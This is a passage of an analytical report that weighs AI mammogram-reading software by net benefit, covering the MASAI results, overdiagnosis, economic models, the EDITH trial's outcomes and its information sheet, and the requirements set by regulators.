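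Later studies may find a smaller reduction. If every woman in the top 6.9% benefited as much, MRI would prevent 1.3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened, which is about three-quarters of the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control group. Yet in Norway, the 10% of women with Transpara's highest score had fewer than half of the later interval cancers. AISmartDensity was built for this task and may do better, but the women who took part may also have been at unusually high risk, or chance may have inflated the result.

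Hall gives no figures for false positives, biopsies or the total number of cancers found. DENSE provides a rough guide to false positives, since MRI caused about 80 per 1,000 women there. At the same rate, ScreenTrustMRI would have had about four false positives for each interval cancer prevented, compared with about 20 in DENSE. Even at twice that rate, choosing women by AI would cause far fewer false positives for each interval cancer prevented.

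The additional cancers are harder to judge. Ciurescu and colleagues report that MRI found roughly four times as many cancers per 1,000 examinations in ScreenTrustMRI as when women were selected by breast density. Some would have become interval cancers, some could have been found at the next mammogram without harm from the delay, and some may never have caused trouble. The main outcome cannot separate the last two kinds, because a small harmless tumour found by MRI does not count as a failure. But unlike the paired trials, ScreenTrustMRI has a control group, and 27 months is long enough in Sweden for most women to have had their next mammogram. Comparing all cancers diagnosed in the two groups by then would give a first estimate of how many extra diagnoses the MRI caused.

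## Calculating the net benefit of an AI reader

The trials of AI readers report cancers found and false alarms separately. When both go up, as they did in Córdoba, someone has to judge whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra false alarms. Decision curve analysis makes that judgement explicit. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006 because measures of accuracy do not directly show whether a test is useful to patients, and full economic models are too unwieldy for everyday use.

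### The formula

The method gives each way of reading mammograms a single score:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ women screened) − (false positives ÷ women screened) × p ÷ (1 − p)

A true positive is a recalled woman who has cancer. The threshold probability, p, is the chance of cancer at which recalling a woman becomes worthwhile. If p is 2%, recalling 100 women is only just worthwhile when two have cancer and 98 do not. Finding one cancer is therefore worth 49 false alarms, so each false alarm subtracts 1/49 of a cancer from the net benefit. This weight is p ÷ (1 − p), or 0.02 ÷ 0.98. If p is 10%, finding one cancer is worth only nine false alarms.

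The threshold is the chance of cancer in the least suspicious woman worth recalling, and most recalled women are well above it. In MASAI's AI group, 30.5% of recalled women had cancer. Two per cent is a natural starting point because American radiologists already use it. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) notes that a finding rated probably harmless on BI-RADS, the standard American scale for reporting mammograms, has less than a 2% chance of being cancer. That limit mostly governs biopsies, and a recall is a milder step, so some people would accept a lower threshold.

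Nobody has to agree on an exact value of p. Researchers calculate the net benefit for a range of thresholds and plot the results as a curve. If one way of reading mammograms has a higher net benefit across the whole range, the choice of p doesn't change which is better. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) count it as an advantage that the method works directly on a study's own data, without outside information on costs or preferences.

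### The two MASAI groups

The table applies the formula to the exact counts from Hernström and colleagues, with p at 2%.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.372 | 4.955 |
| False positives per 1,000 | 14.554 | 14.469 |
| Deduction for false positives (1/49 each) | 0.297 | 0.295 |
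| Net benefit per 1,000 | 6.075 | 4.660 |

The AI group's net benefit was higher by 1.4 per 1,000 women, which is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 with no additional false alarms. Allowing for chance, the difference could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3. Recalling nobody has a net benefit of zero, and recalling every woman has a net benefit of about −12 per 1,000, because the 992 false alarms would outweigh the eight cancers found.

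The difference in false alarms between the groups reduces the AI group's lead by only 0.002. AI-supported reading stays ahead until the threshold p reaches 94%, at which one false alarm counts as much as about 16 detected cancers. The standard formula therefore strongly favours AI-supported reading in MASAI at any reasonable threshold.

The guide's formula instead multiplies sensitivity by the share of women who have cancer, which gives the same score within each group. But MASAI assigned women at random, so it is reasonable to assume that cancer was equally common in both groups, at about 7.3 per 1,000. On that assumption, the AI group's lead shrinks from 1.4 to 0.5 per 1,000. The two results differ because of the 65 additional diagnoses in the AI group. The true lead is 1.4 if the software found those cancers early, 0.5 if the AI group happened to include more women with cancer, and less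 than 0.5 if the 65 women were overdiagnosed.

### Adding overdiagnosis to the formula

The standard formula shares a flaw with the usual measures of accuracy, because it counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a full benefit. To correct this, let q be the share of the extra cancers that are overdiagnosed. Let h be the harm of one needless diagnosis and treatment, as a multiple of the benefit of one timely diagnosis. Each timely diagnosis then adds 1 and each overdiagnosis subtracts h:

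gain from AI = extra cancers × (1 − q − h × q) − extra false positives × p ÷ (1 − p)

If a needless treatment does as much harm as a timely diagnosis does good, h is 1. The gain in MASAI is then zero when q is 49.9%, so the software did more good than harm if fewer than 38 of the 76 additional cancers were overdiagnosed. The next table gives the gain per 1,000 women for other values, with p still at 2%.

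| Share of extra cancers overdiagnosed | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 86% (65 of the 76) | −0.4 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Break-even share | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The 15% row uses the average that Ryser's team estimated for all cancers found at screening, which is probably too low here. The 86% row is the extreme case in which all 65 additional diagnoses were unnecessary. When h is 1, MASAI's published results therefore fit anything from a gain of 1.4 to a loss of 1.0 per 1,000, even before allowing for chance. Raising p from 2% to 10% changes the result by less than 0.01.

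A stricter calculation counts only the interval cancers that the software prevents, which gives a gain of 0.2 per 1,000. This is the minimum benefit, because it leaves out cancers that would have caused symptoms after more than two years.

### What it means to set h at 1

A timely diagnosis often doesn't change how long a woman lives, so its value is an average over many women. The British panel's figures give a rough idea of that average. About half of the 681 cancers diagnosed among 10,000 women, or 340, would be found at screening. Subtracting the 129 overdiagnosed cancers leaves about 210, and finding them prevents 43 deaths, or about one for every five timely diagnoses.

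On that estimate, setting h at 1 treats five needless courses of cancer treatment as equal to one death. Many people would consider the death worse, which is a reason to set h below 1 and would put the break-even share above half. But the cancers that only AI-supported reading finds are probably less dangerous than average. If finding ten of them saved one life instead of two, each would bring half the benefit, so h would double from 1 to 2 and the break-even share would drop from half to a third.

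### American false alarms and other thresholds

American radiologists raise about 90 false alarms for every 1,000 digital mammograms, six times as many as in MASAI, so even a small proportional increase affects many women. The first three rows of the next table assume that the software finds MASAI's 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000. The last two rows use results from earlier sections. Each cell gives the break-even share of overdiagnosis with h at 1.

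| | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI as measured | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| American rate, 0.6% more false alarms (as in MASAI) | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| American rate, 10% more false alarms | 44% | 33% | 15% |
| AI as an extra reader in Germany, 14 false alarms per extra cancer | 36% | 13% | none |
| Computer-aided detection, 156 false alarms per extra cancer | none | none | none |

"None" means that the harm exceeds the benefit even if no cancer is overdiagnosed. Computer-aided detection fails the test at every threshold above 0.6%.

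A 10% rise is plausible, since MASAI's confidence interval extends to 11%. In the United States, it would mean nine more false alarms per 1,000 women. Whether that matters depends on p, but American practice limits the choice of p. With about four cancers found and 90 false alarms per 1,000 women, American screening has a negative net benefit at any threshold above 4.4%. Anyone who considers that screening worthwhile has already accepted a lower p, so the 2% column is the most relevant for American clinics.

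### The Moscow study

Pamova and colleagues in Moscow have used the term net benefit for a method of choosing the operating point. They analysed mammograms from 663,606 women over 40, which three AI programs had scored between 2020 and 2022. They compared their method with the Youden index, which picks the operating point with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

| Average over seven software versions | Youden index | Moscow method |
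|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64% | 87% |
| Specificity | 80% | 49% |

The Youden index is a poor guide for screening because it gives a percentage point of specificity the same weight as a point of sensitivity, although a point of specificity affects far more women. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) likewise distinguishes the accuracy that the index measures from the usefulness that net benefit measures.

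The Moscow method does not measure net benefit either. The team wrote two new formulas, one that subtracts correct all-clears from correct detections and one that subtracts missed cases from false alarms, and set the operating point where the two curves crossed. Neither formula has an obvious meaning, since the first subtracts one benefit from another and the second subtracts one harm from another. Specificity was between 48% and 51% for every version of every program, so the method flagged about half of healthy women however good the software was.

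The abstract reports that false positives fell threefold, but the discussion reports that they tripled. The fall in specificity shows that they rose about two and a half times. The study counted a woman as a case if a radiologist had reported her mammogram as suspicious, without checking whether she had cancer. By that definition, 2.9% of the women were cases.

The standard formula gives a clearer assessment of these results. The new operating points added about 45 false alarms for each additional suspicious mammogram, which is just acceptable at a p of 2%. If half of the women with suspicious mammograms had cancer, roughly the proportion among German women advised to have a biopsy, there were about 90 added false alarms for each additional cancer, which is too many at that p.

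Pamova's team could have derived a threshold from its own cost figures. A false positive costs the Russian health system at most 4,886 roubles, while treating stage 3 cancer costs 247,907 roubles more than treating stage 1. Catching a cancer at stage 1 instead of stage 3 therefore saves enough to pay for 51 false positives, which corresponds to a p of 1.9%. Catching it at stage 1 instead of stage 2 pays for 25, which corresponds to a p of 3.9%. These thresholds count only money, but readers can see how they were calculated.

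### Economic models

Health economists put benefits and harms on one scale by counting quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less. How much a year counts depends on its utility, a value usually between 0 (as bad as death) and 1 (full health) that researchers derive from questionnaires. An economic model simulates thousands of women under each way of reading mammograms and adds up their QALYs and the costs of their care.

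In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) simulated British women invited to screening from the age of 50, using accuracy results from the Stockholm trial ScreenTrustCAD. Replacing both radiologists with AI saved £159.55 per woman and gained 0.00009 QALYs, or about 47 minutes of healthy life, though the confidence interval for the gain includes a loss. Replacing one radiologist saved £31.07 and gained 0.00019 QALYs. Adding AI to two radiologists gained the most health, 0.00023 QALYs, but cost an extra £72.79.

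Hill and Roadevin conclude that full replacement is certain to be the most cost-effective option. It can be so even though it might harm health, because they follow the British convention of valuing a QALY at £20,000. At that value, the health gain is worth £1.80 per woman, so nearly all the advantage is money saved. Much of the saving depends on the cost of a radiologist's time. Hill and Roadevin put one reading at £25.11. Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023) put it at £5.90 in an earlier British model and found that replacing one radiologist saved only £4.89 per woman (*Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*).

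Overdiagnosis cannot increase in Hill and Roadevin's model because they assumed that the cancers AI detects are at the same stages as those radiologists detect and are overdiagnosed equally often. Among 100,000 women, 8,941 are diagnosed with cancer under each of the four ways of reading, so a more sensitive reader adds no cases. In MASAI, the total rose. Hill and Roadevin acknowledge this limitation and call for research on whether AI changes the rate of overdiagnosis.

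*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) made a similar assumption with larger consequences. The model used MASAI's interim results and assumed that AI finds no additional cancers overall, so each extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have been an interval cancer. This roughly halved interval cancers in the model, but Gommers and colleagues later reported a reduction of only 12%. The model's gain of 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women is therefore almost certainly too high. Its saving of €59 per woman is also doubtful, because the software's licence cost as much as it saved in radiologists' time and the net saving came from treating fewer advanced cancers.

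The Swedish utility values are still useful for estimating h. A woman treated for DCIS loses 0.018 QALYs, less than a week of healthy life. A woman with stage I cancer loses the same amount every year for nine years, or 0.16 in total. In the model, each earlier diagnosis gains roughly 0.6 QALYs, so h is about a quarter for an overdiagnosed stage I cancer, and AI would break even only if 80% of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. But if the gain from an earlier diagnosis is a quarter of what Lyth's team assumed, h is again about 1.

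### AI alone in Singapore

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows the sharpest conflict between detection and false alarms. The study simulated 10,000 women from the age of 50, with 40% attending screening, and compared two radiologists, one radiologist with AI, and AI alone. The last row applies the standard formula to the study's counts.

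| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 38,628 | 38,621 | 38,598 |
| Cancers found | 343 | 349 | 372 |
| False positives | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |
| QALYs gained over two radiologists | – | 15.9 | 72.0 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 mammograms (p = 2%) | 7.9 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

AI alone ranks first on QALYs and last on net benefit. Compared with two radiologists, it found 29 more cancers and raised 2,335 more false alarms, or about 80 for each additional cancer. It has a higher net benefit than two radiologists only if the threshold probability p is below 1.2%, and a higher net benefit than one radiologist with AI only if p is below 0.8%.

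The rankings differ because the Singapore model seems to include the financial cost of false alarms but no loss of quality of life. Other models include that loss. *The Early Detection of Breast Cancer Using Liquid Biopsies*, which compares blood tests with mammography, implies a loss of two to three days of healthy life per false alarm. At that rate, AI alone would lose about 17 of its 72 QALYs and still rank first.

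The remaining disagreement is about the value of finding a cancer. In the Singapore model, each additional cancer is worth 2.5 QALYs, or about 350 false alarms at two to three days each, compared with 49 at a p of 2%. But the model assumes that about a third of the additional cancers are late-stage, the same share as among the other cancers. In MASAI, the additional cancers were mostly small, and the number larger than 20 mm did not rise. If the additional cancers in Singapore were similar, 2.5 QALYs each would be far too high.

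Goh and colleagues prefer one radiologist with AI, which saved money, improved health and reduced false alarms. They call the false alarms from AI alone a practical and ethical barrier.

### Where the models get their values

The models' estimates of the health gain vary enormously, as do the assumptions behind them.

| Model | QALYs gained per 1,000 women | Overdiagnosis | Do false alarms lower quality of life? | Source of utility values |
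|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas-Palacios and colleagues, one radiologist and AI | −0.1 | DCIS never progresses, but women are treated for it | No | UK population averages and studies of patients |
| Hill and Roadevin, one radiologist and AI | 0.2 | Same number of diagnoses for every reader | Yes | UK population averages and studies of patients |
| Goh and colleagues, one radiologist and AI | 1.6 | No loss of well-being counted | Apparently not | A Singapore thesis that adapted a Korean study |
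| Lyth and colleagues, AI triage | 10.8 | No additional cancers, by assumption | No | Swedish population averages and a study of patients |

Some of the utility values are hard to believe. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues give a year with advanced cancer a higher utility (0.740) than the first year with the least serious group of invasive cancers (0.704). The values come from different studies, and the one for advanced cancer is very imprecise.

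The smallest differences in their results also mean little. False alarms did not reduce QALYs in the model, yet raising the software's specificity increased them. Raising its sensitivity reduced them slightly. Both changes are probably random variation in the simulation, and they are as large as the health gains that Hill and Roadevin report.

An American model was much less favourable to AI, mainly because of DCIS. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (Andersen, Kunst and Richman) modelled adding Saige-Dx software to tomosynthesis every two years from age 40 to 74. For every 1,000 women in the model, the software prevented 49 false positives and 0.13 deaths and gained 3.09 QALYs, but it cost an additional $936,430. That is $303,279 per QALY, about three times what the researchers considered acceptable.

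The software increased DCIS diagnoses by 21%, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds AI not cost-effective for breast cancer screening*. Treating the extra cases was so expensive that AI would not have been cost-effective at any price. Of these five models, this is the only one with a result clearly against AI, and the only one in which finding more DCIS decides the result. Its health gain is puzzling, because it amounts to 24 QALYs for each death prevented, compared with half a QALY in Hill and Roadevin's figures for replacing one radiologist. The two models must differ greatly in the value they give to something other than deaths.

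Researchers can model overdiagnosis directly. *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)*, the design paper for a Dutch tomosynthesis trial, describes a simulation that will subtract the number of cancers diagnosed without screening from the number diagnosed with it. Doing the same subtraction for AI and ordinary reading would produce an estimate of overdiagnosis, which the British and Swedish models fixed in advance.

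### Who chooses the weights

One objection to all these calculations is that p, h and the utilities are value judgements. A woman who dreads cancer may accept hundreds of false alarms for one early diagnosis, while another may care most about avoiding unnecessary surgery. These values can decide the result. The ASCO Post reports that in a set of American models, the value of digital mammography for women in their forties depended on how they felt about false positives. No trial can show which woman is right, and a health authority that sets one p for everybody overrides some women's preferences.

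But a detection rate contains weights too. The extended formula reduces to it when p is zero and h is −1, which treats a false alarm as harmless and an unnecessary cancer diagnosis as being as beneficial as a timely one. Hardly anyone would defend those values. A limit on recalls leaves h at −1 and adds an odd weight for false alarms, treating every one below the limit as harmless and the next as unacceptable.

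## What the EDITH trial and the regulators measure

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), the largest trial of AI in breast screening so far, will judge the software mainly by a target for cancers found and a limit on recalls. It is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 British screening centres. The Department of Health and Social Care announced the trial in February 2025, in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, and it launched publicly on 23 November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the trial will cost £10 million and recruitment is expected to take three years. Cambridgeshire is the first area to start.

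### How the trial works

Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick and Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at Cambridge, lead the trial. They describe its design in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a public registry of clinical trials. The researchers randomly assign whole clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone who attends a centre on a given day has her mammogram read in the same way. There are three ways, with about 220,000 women in each group:

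- In the control group, two people read each mammogram, as usual.
- In the second-reader group, one person reads the mammogram and the AI then checks it for cancers that the reader may have missed.
- In the triage group, the AI scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low and two people if it is high, and they know the score.

Disagreements between readers go to arbitration. In the triage group, every mammogram with a very high score also goes to arbitration, whatever the readers thought of it. This guards against readers dismissing the software's warnings too quickly, although the British tests of Google's system showed that arbitrators can do the same.

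EDITH will test several AI products. Each centre will use one approved product, chosen at random, for both AI groups. The main result will therefore be an average across products, so good results from one could mask poor results from another. To compare the products directly, the researchers will run them all on stored mammograms towards the end of the trial.

Some mammograms are unsuitable for the software, such as those of women with breast implants. Two people read these instead, but the researchers still count each woman in her assigned group. This makes the results more realistic than those of studies that exclude such women, because a screening programme has to serve them too.

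### The target and the limit

EDITH has two primary outcomes, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers compare each AI group separately with the control group. They regard detecting one more cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, and they will count up to two more recalls per 1,000 as no worse than current practice.

The figure of one extra cancer per 1,000 comes from MASAI's interim analysis, where it was a 20% increase. English screening already finds about nine per 1,000, so the same gain would be only an 11% increase. About half of the extra cancers in MASAI's interim analysis were in situ, and EDITH's detection rate will count such cancers in full.

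The registered test for detection is ambiguous. The researchers call it a test of superiority, but their null hypothesis (the assumption they hope to reject) is that the difference is smaller than one per 1,000, rather than zero. Read literally, the test would require an observed gain of about 1.6 per 1,000, because the whole margin of error would have to lie above one. Even MASAI's final gain of 1.4 would be too small. The trial's size suggests that the researchers mean a less demanding test. With 220,000 women per group, the trial would have roughly a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from zero if the true gain were one per 1,000, and researchers usually plan for about that chance.

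The limit on recalls came from discussions with patient representatives and researchers. It is strict partly because the researchers count every recalled woman, including those who turn out to have cancer, so each additional cancer found uses up part of the allowance. If screening finds one more cancer per 1,000 women and recalls two more women, only one of those extra recalls can be a false alarm.

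The second reason is statistical. To pass, an AI group must show that an increase of more than two per 1,000 is unlikely, so the observed increase has to be well below two. If about 4% of women are recalled, as in the London centres that tested Google's system, the observed increase could be no more than about 0.8 per 1,000. A system that found one more cancer per 1,000 would have to reduce false alarms slightly to pass.

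MASAI's result would fail EDITH's test for non-inferiority on recall, even though it is excellent by the standard formula for net benefit. AI-supported reading in MASAI led to 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women, of which 1.4 were cancers and 0.1 were false alarms.

Counting all recalls makes more sense as a limit on clinics' workload, because a recalled woman needs an appointment whether or not she has cancer. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, points out in *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) that assessing recalled women takes far more staff than reading X-rays. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, so two more recalls per 1,000 would mean assessing 4,200 more women. But the recall rate is a poor measure of harm to women, because finding a dangerous tumour counts the same as a false alarm.

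### Why the margins are not an exchange rate

The EDITH researchers cannot have meant the two figures together to imply that one cancer is worth two recalls, or one false alarm. In a calculation of net benefit, a weight of one false alarm per cancer would correspond to a threshold probability of 50%, and hardly anyone would refuse to recall a woman with a 40% chance of cancer.

EDITH's researchers apply a separate test to each measure, so a large gain on one cannot make up for a small loss on the other, as it could with an exchange rate. The next table shows four hypothetical results, treated as exact, with the threshold probability p at 2%. The last row sets the harm of an overdiagnosis equal to the benefit of a timely diagnosis.

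| Change per 1,000 women | Detection target | Recall limit | Change in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more cancer, 2 more recalls | met | met | +0.98 |
| 3 more cancers, 5 more recalls | met | exceeded | +2.96 |
| No more cancers, 5 fewer recalls | missed | met | +0.10 |
| 1 more cancer, which is overdiagnosed, and no more recalls | met | met | −0.98 |

The worst result in the table passes both tests, but the best one fails on recall. The third result would spare more than 10,000 British women a false alarm every year without reducing detection, but it would miss the detection target.

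Separate limits still have advantages. They are easy to explain, they protect clinics from too many recalls, and the researchers had to set them before seeing any results. They also don't require anyone to agree on how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. But if an AI system meets the target and exceeds the limit, or misses the target and stays within the limit, the trial's rules provide no way to decide whether the NHS should use it.

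The detection target also fits poorly with how the NHS intends to use the results. According to a Cambridge University announcement reported by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Zhang, 2026), the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present system. A system that found just as many cancers with far less work would meet that condition but miss the target. EDITH could still provide the necessary evidence. If the detection rates came out equal, the margin of error would rule out a loss of more than about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers would then have to decide whether a possible loss of that size was acceptable, since the registry entry sets no limit.

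### What comes later and what is missing

The researchers plan the primary analysis for the end of the four-year trial, before they have counted the interval cancers. They will do a final analysis once every woman has had a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up.

| Measure | Place in EDITH | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, women recalled | primary | end of the trial |
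| Size, type and grade of the cancers | secondary | probably end of the trial |
| Arbitrations, workload and cost | secondary | probably end of the trial |
| Interval cancers within three years | secondary | final analysis |
| Cancers found at the next round | secondary | final analysis |
| Overdiagnosis | not listed | – |
| Deaths from breast cancer | not listed | – |
| Distress after a false alarm | not listed | – |

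According to the registry entry, recruitment was to run from May 2026 to November 2028. If it instead takes three years from the November 2026 launch, the last women will have their mammograms in late 2029, and the three-year count of interval cancers will not be complete until late 2032.

EDITH's results should be worth waiting for, because its groups are about four times the size of MASAI's and English women go longer between screens. If three women per 1,000 develop an interval cancer within three years (roughly the Norwegian two-year rate extended by a year), each group will have about 660 interval cancers. If AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, the figure MASAI observed, EDITH would have about a 60% chance of showing the reduction in either AI group, whereas MASAI had little chance of showing it.

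The researchers do not list overdiagnosis as an outcome, but they can also learn something about it. They will have the numbers of cancers found at the first screen, interval cancers and cancers found at the next round, and could add these up for each group. As with MASAI, what the total means depends on how the women's next mammograms are read.

Women screened in late 2026 will return for their next screen from late 2029, at about the time of the primary analysis. If the detection and recall results are good, the NHS may want to introduce AI immediately. Most of the control women would then have AI-assisted reading at their second screen, and the software would find their harmless tumours too. An early decision based on detection could therefore remove the best chance of learning how many of the detected cancers were overdiagnosed. The NHS could avoid this by keeping ordinary double reading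 at the trial centres for one more screening round.

The EDITH researchers do plan to measure one related harm by counting cases of atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but indicate a higher risk of it. A more sensitive reader may also find more atypia, and women who learn they have it may face further tests and years of worry.

The EDITH trial will also include a cost-effectiveness analysis for each product and for different groups of women. This analysis could put benefits and harms on one scale, but only if its model lets the number of overdiagnosed women vary between the three groups. The earlier British model by Hill and Roadevin did not let that number vary.

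### The information sheet

Women at the participating centres are in the trial unless they opt out. Their invitation letter links to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (current version 19 May 2026). Under possible disadvantages, the researchers explain that AI may mark more areas as suspicious, that more women may be recalled as a result, and that some may feel anxious. They describe the additional radiation risk from further X-rays as extremely small.

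The sheet lists among the possible benefits that some studies have found more cancers with AI. It does not mention overdiagnosis, so women would not learn from it that some of these cancers might never have harmed anyone.

The omission matters more if the trial succeeds. If one more cancer is found per 1,000 women in the two AI groups, 440 more women would be diagnosed. If 15% of them were overdiagnosed, the average Ryser and colleagues estimated for screening in general, 66 women would be treated for cancer unnecessarily because of the trial. At the recall limit there would be about 440 more false alarms, but these are usually over within weeks.

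The risk of overdiagnosis from ordinary double reading belongs in the general screening leaflet, which was the main focus of the old dispute over what to tell women. But any overdiagnosis that occurs only because AI read the mammogram is a risk of taking part in the trial, just like the additional recalls that the sheet describes. One sentence in the sheet would be enough to mention it, and could add that nobody yet knows how large the risk is.

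### What the UK National Screening Committee requires

The UK National Screening Committee's general standard is net benefit. Its *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025) explains that the committee recommends screening only if the benefits outweigh the harms, and that it needs evidence of fewer deaths from cancer. The *UK National Screening Committee position statement on surrogate outcomes in cancer screening trials* (2026) applies the same kind of assessment to changes in existing programmes. The committee weighs reductions in death and illness against harms such as false positives and overdiagnosis, and also considers fairness, acceptability, feasibility and cost.

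Breast screening itself never went through this process. The UK National Screening Committee's *Breast cancer* page explains that the British programme began in 1988, before the committee existed, and that the committee relies on the Marmot review for the balance of benefit and harm. The programme prevents about 1,300 deaths each year, which at the review's ratio of three overdiagnosed women per death prevented means that about 3,900 women are overdiagnosed.

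In 2021 a review for the committee found the evidence on AI reading insufficient in quality and quantity. In the *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues set out what evidence would persuade the committee. They explain that sensitivity alone is not informative enough. The committee also wants to know which kinds of cancer the software finds and how its use affects interval cancers, and it wants specificity to be no worse than it is now.

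The committee also explains why the usual early studies cannot settle the matter. In most studies of old mammograms, the original readers' decisions determined which follow-up tests women had, so if the software flags a woman those readers passed as normal, there is no biopsy to show whether it was right. Radiologists read differently in laboratory tests than in a clinic. The committee therefore asks for studies in live screening that show how staff respond to the software and what happens to the women.

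The UK National Screening Committee recognised the problem of overdiagnosis from the start. Its *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) gives the detection of cancers that would never do harm as an example of how AI could shift the balance. Surprisingly, EDITH's list of outcomes omits these cancers, although the committee helped to set up the trial and Taylor-Phillips leads it.

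When the committee announced funding for such a trial in 2023, it used a simpler test. AI would have to find at least as many cancers as current practice and be just as good at giving the all-clear. Software could meet this accuracy requirement even if it missed one dangerous tumour for every extra harmless one it found. The 2022 criteria are much better, because data on interval cancers and types of cancer would show whether this was happening.

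The committee has asked for evidence of accuracy, patient outcomes and net benefit at different times, and its general rules use net benefit as the standard. It has not published how many false alarms or overdiagnoses it would accept for each additional timely diagnosis. EDITH's first results will provide the evidence needed for the 2023 test and part of the 2022 criteria, but the data on interval cancers will come about three years later.

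### European and American requirements

The European Commission's breast screening guidelines also aim at net benefit. They use GRADE, an international procedure for turning evidence into recommendations. A panel judges how large the desirable and undesirable effects of a change are, how certain the evidence is, how much people value each outcome, and whether the desirable effects outweigh the undesirable ones. The procedure is the same for AI as for any other change to screening.

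Under GRADE, the panel must consider harms, but it states its conclusion in words, for instance that the balance probably favours the change. It doesn't have to say how many false alarms it would accept to detect one more cancer. The panel can also make a conditional recommendation when the evidence is weak, so a recommendation for AI would not by itself mean that trials had shown better outcomes for patients.

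In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell its software, not whether a screening programme should use it. Its main requirement is accuracy. In 2020 the FDA moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms into a less strictly regulated class. A company can now usually get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company must also show that the software improves readers' performance, as measured by sensitivity, specificity and similar figures.

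To get clearance, companies commonly have radiologists read a set of old mammograms with and without the software. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues consider this type of laboratory study biased, and it resembles the evidence behind computer-aided detection. It is reasonable evidence that a product can detect cancer, but clearance does not show that women will benefit. The United States also has no national screening committee to ask for more evidence before clinics start using a product.

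Regulatory clearance has not been hard to obtain. In *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, Goh, Goh and colleagues (2025) count more than 20 AI applications for breast imaging with FDA approval, but describe their actual use as generally low. They reviewed 20 publications from 2019 to 2023 and found that evaluations had focused on the software's performance instead of patient outcomes. MASAI's interval cancer results have since improved the evidence, but only for one product used in one way.

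Evidence from American clinics should come from PRISM, a randomised trial funded by the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. One of its leaders is Joann Elmore, who warned in 2022 against repeating the mistake of computer-aided detection. A radiologist reads each mammogram either alone or with AI assistance, and most American clinics would use the software to assist a radiologist in this way. The main aims are more accurate reading and fewer unnecessary recalls, and the researchers will also ask patients and radiologists for their views.

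PRISM therefore concentrates on accuracy, with false alarms as the main harm. That priority is sensible in the United States, where radiologists raise about 90 false alarms per 1,000 mammograms. If AI reduced them by a tenth without missing cancers, nine fewer women in every 1,000 would have a false alarm at each screen. But overdiagnosis could still increase even if recalls fell. Missed cancers are also harder to identify because American women often have a mammogram every year, which leaves less time for interval cancers to appear.

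## The case for and against judging AI readers by net benefit

In February 2025, two weeks after the British government announced the EDITH trial, the *New Statesman* column *AI in breast cancer screening may do more harm than good* connected AI readers with the old dispute about mammography. Whitaker (2025) accepted that software can outperform two radiologists at spotting suspicious changes and does not seem to cause more false alarms. He objected that the screening programme already does net harm, because it overdiagnoses three women for each one it saves from dying of breast cancer, and that AI might make this worse.

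Whitaker argues that screening saves no lives at all, because better treatment has shrunk its benefit and deaths from needless surgery and radiotherapy cancel out the rest. The figures don't support this. With three women overdiagnosed for each death prevented, needless treatment would have to kill one in three overdiagnosed women to cancel out the benefit, or one in six if better treatment had halved the benefit. Treatment does cause some deaths, but nowhere near that many. His worry about AI doesn't depend on this claim, because a programme may do more good than harm overall while the next few cancers it finds do more harm than good.

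### The two disputes compared

| | Mammography, from 2000 | AI readers, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should healthy women have screening? | Who should read the mammograms of women who already attend? |
| Comparison group | Women without an invitation to screening | Women whose mammograms two people read |
| Usual sign of success | Fewer breast cancer deaths, earlier diagnosis | More cancers found, fewer readings |
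| Deaths from breast cancer | Eight trials counted them | MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC have not reported them |
| Overdiagnosis | Missing from Cochrane's official review until 2006 | Not an outcome in MASAI or EDITH |
| Benefit other than health | None | Less work for radiologists |
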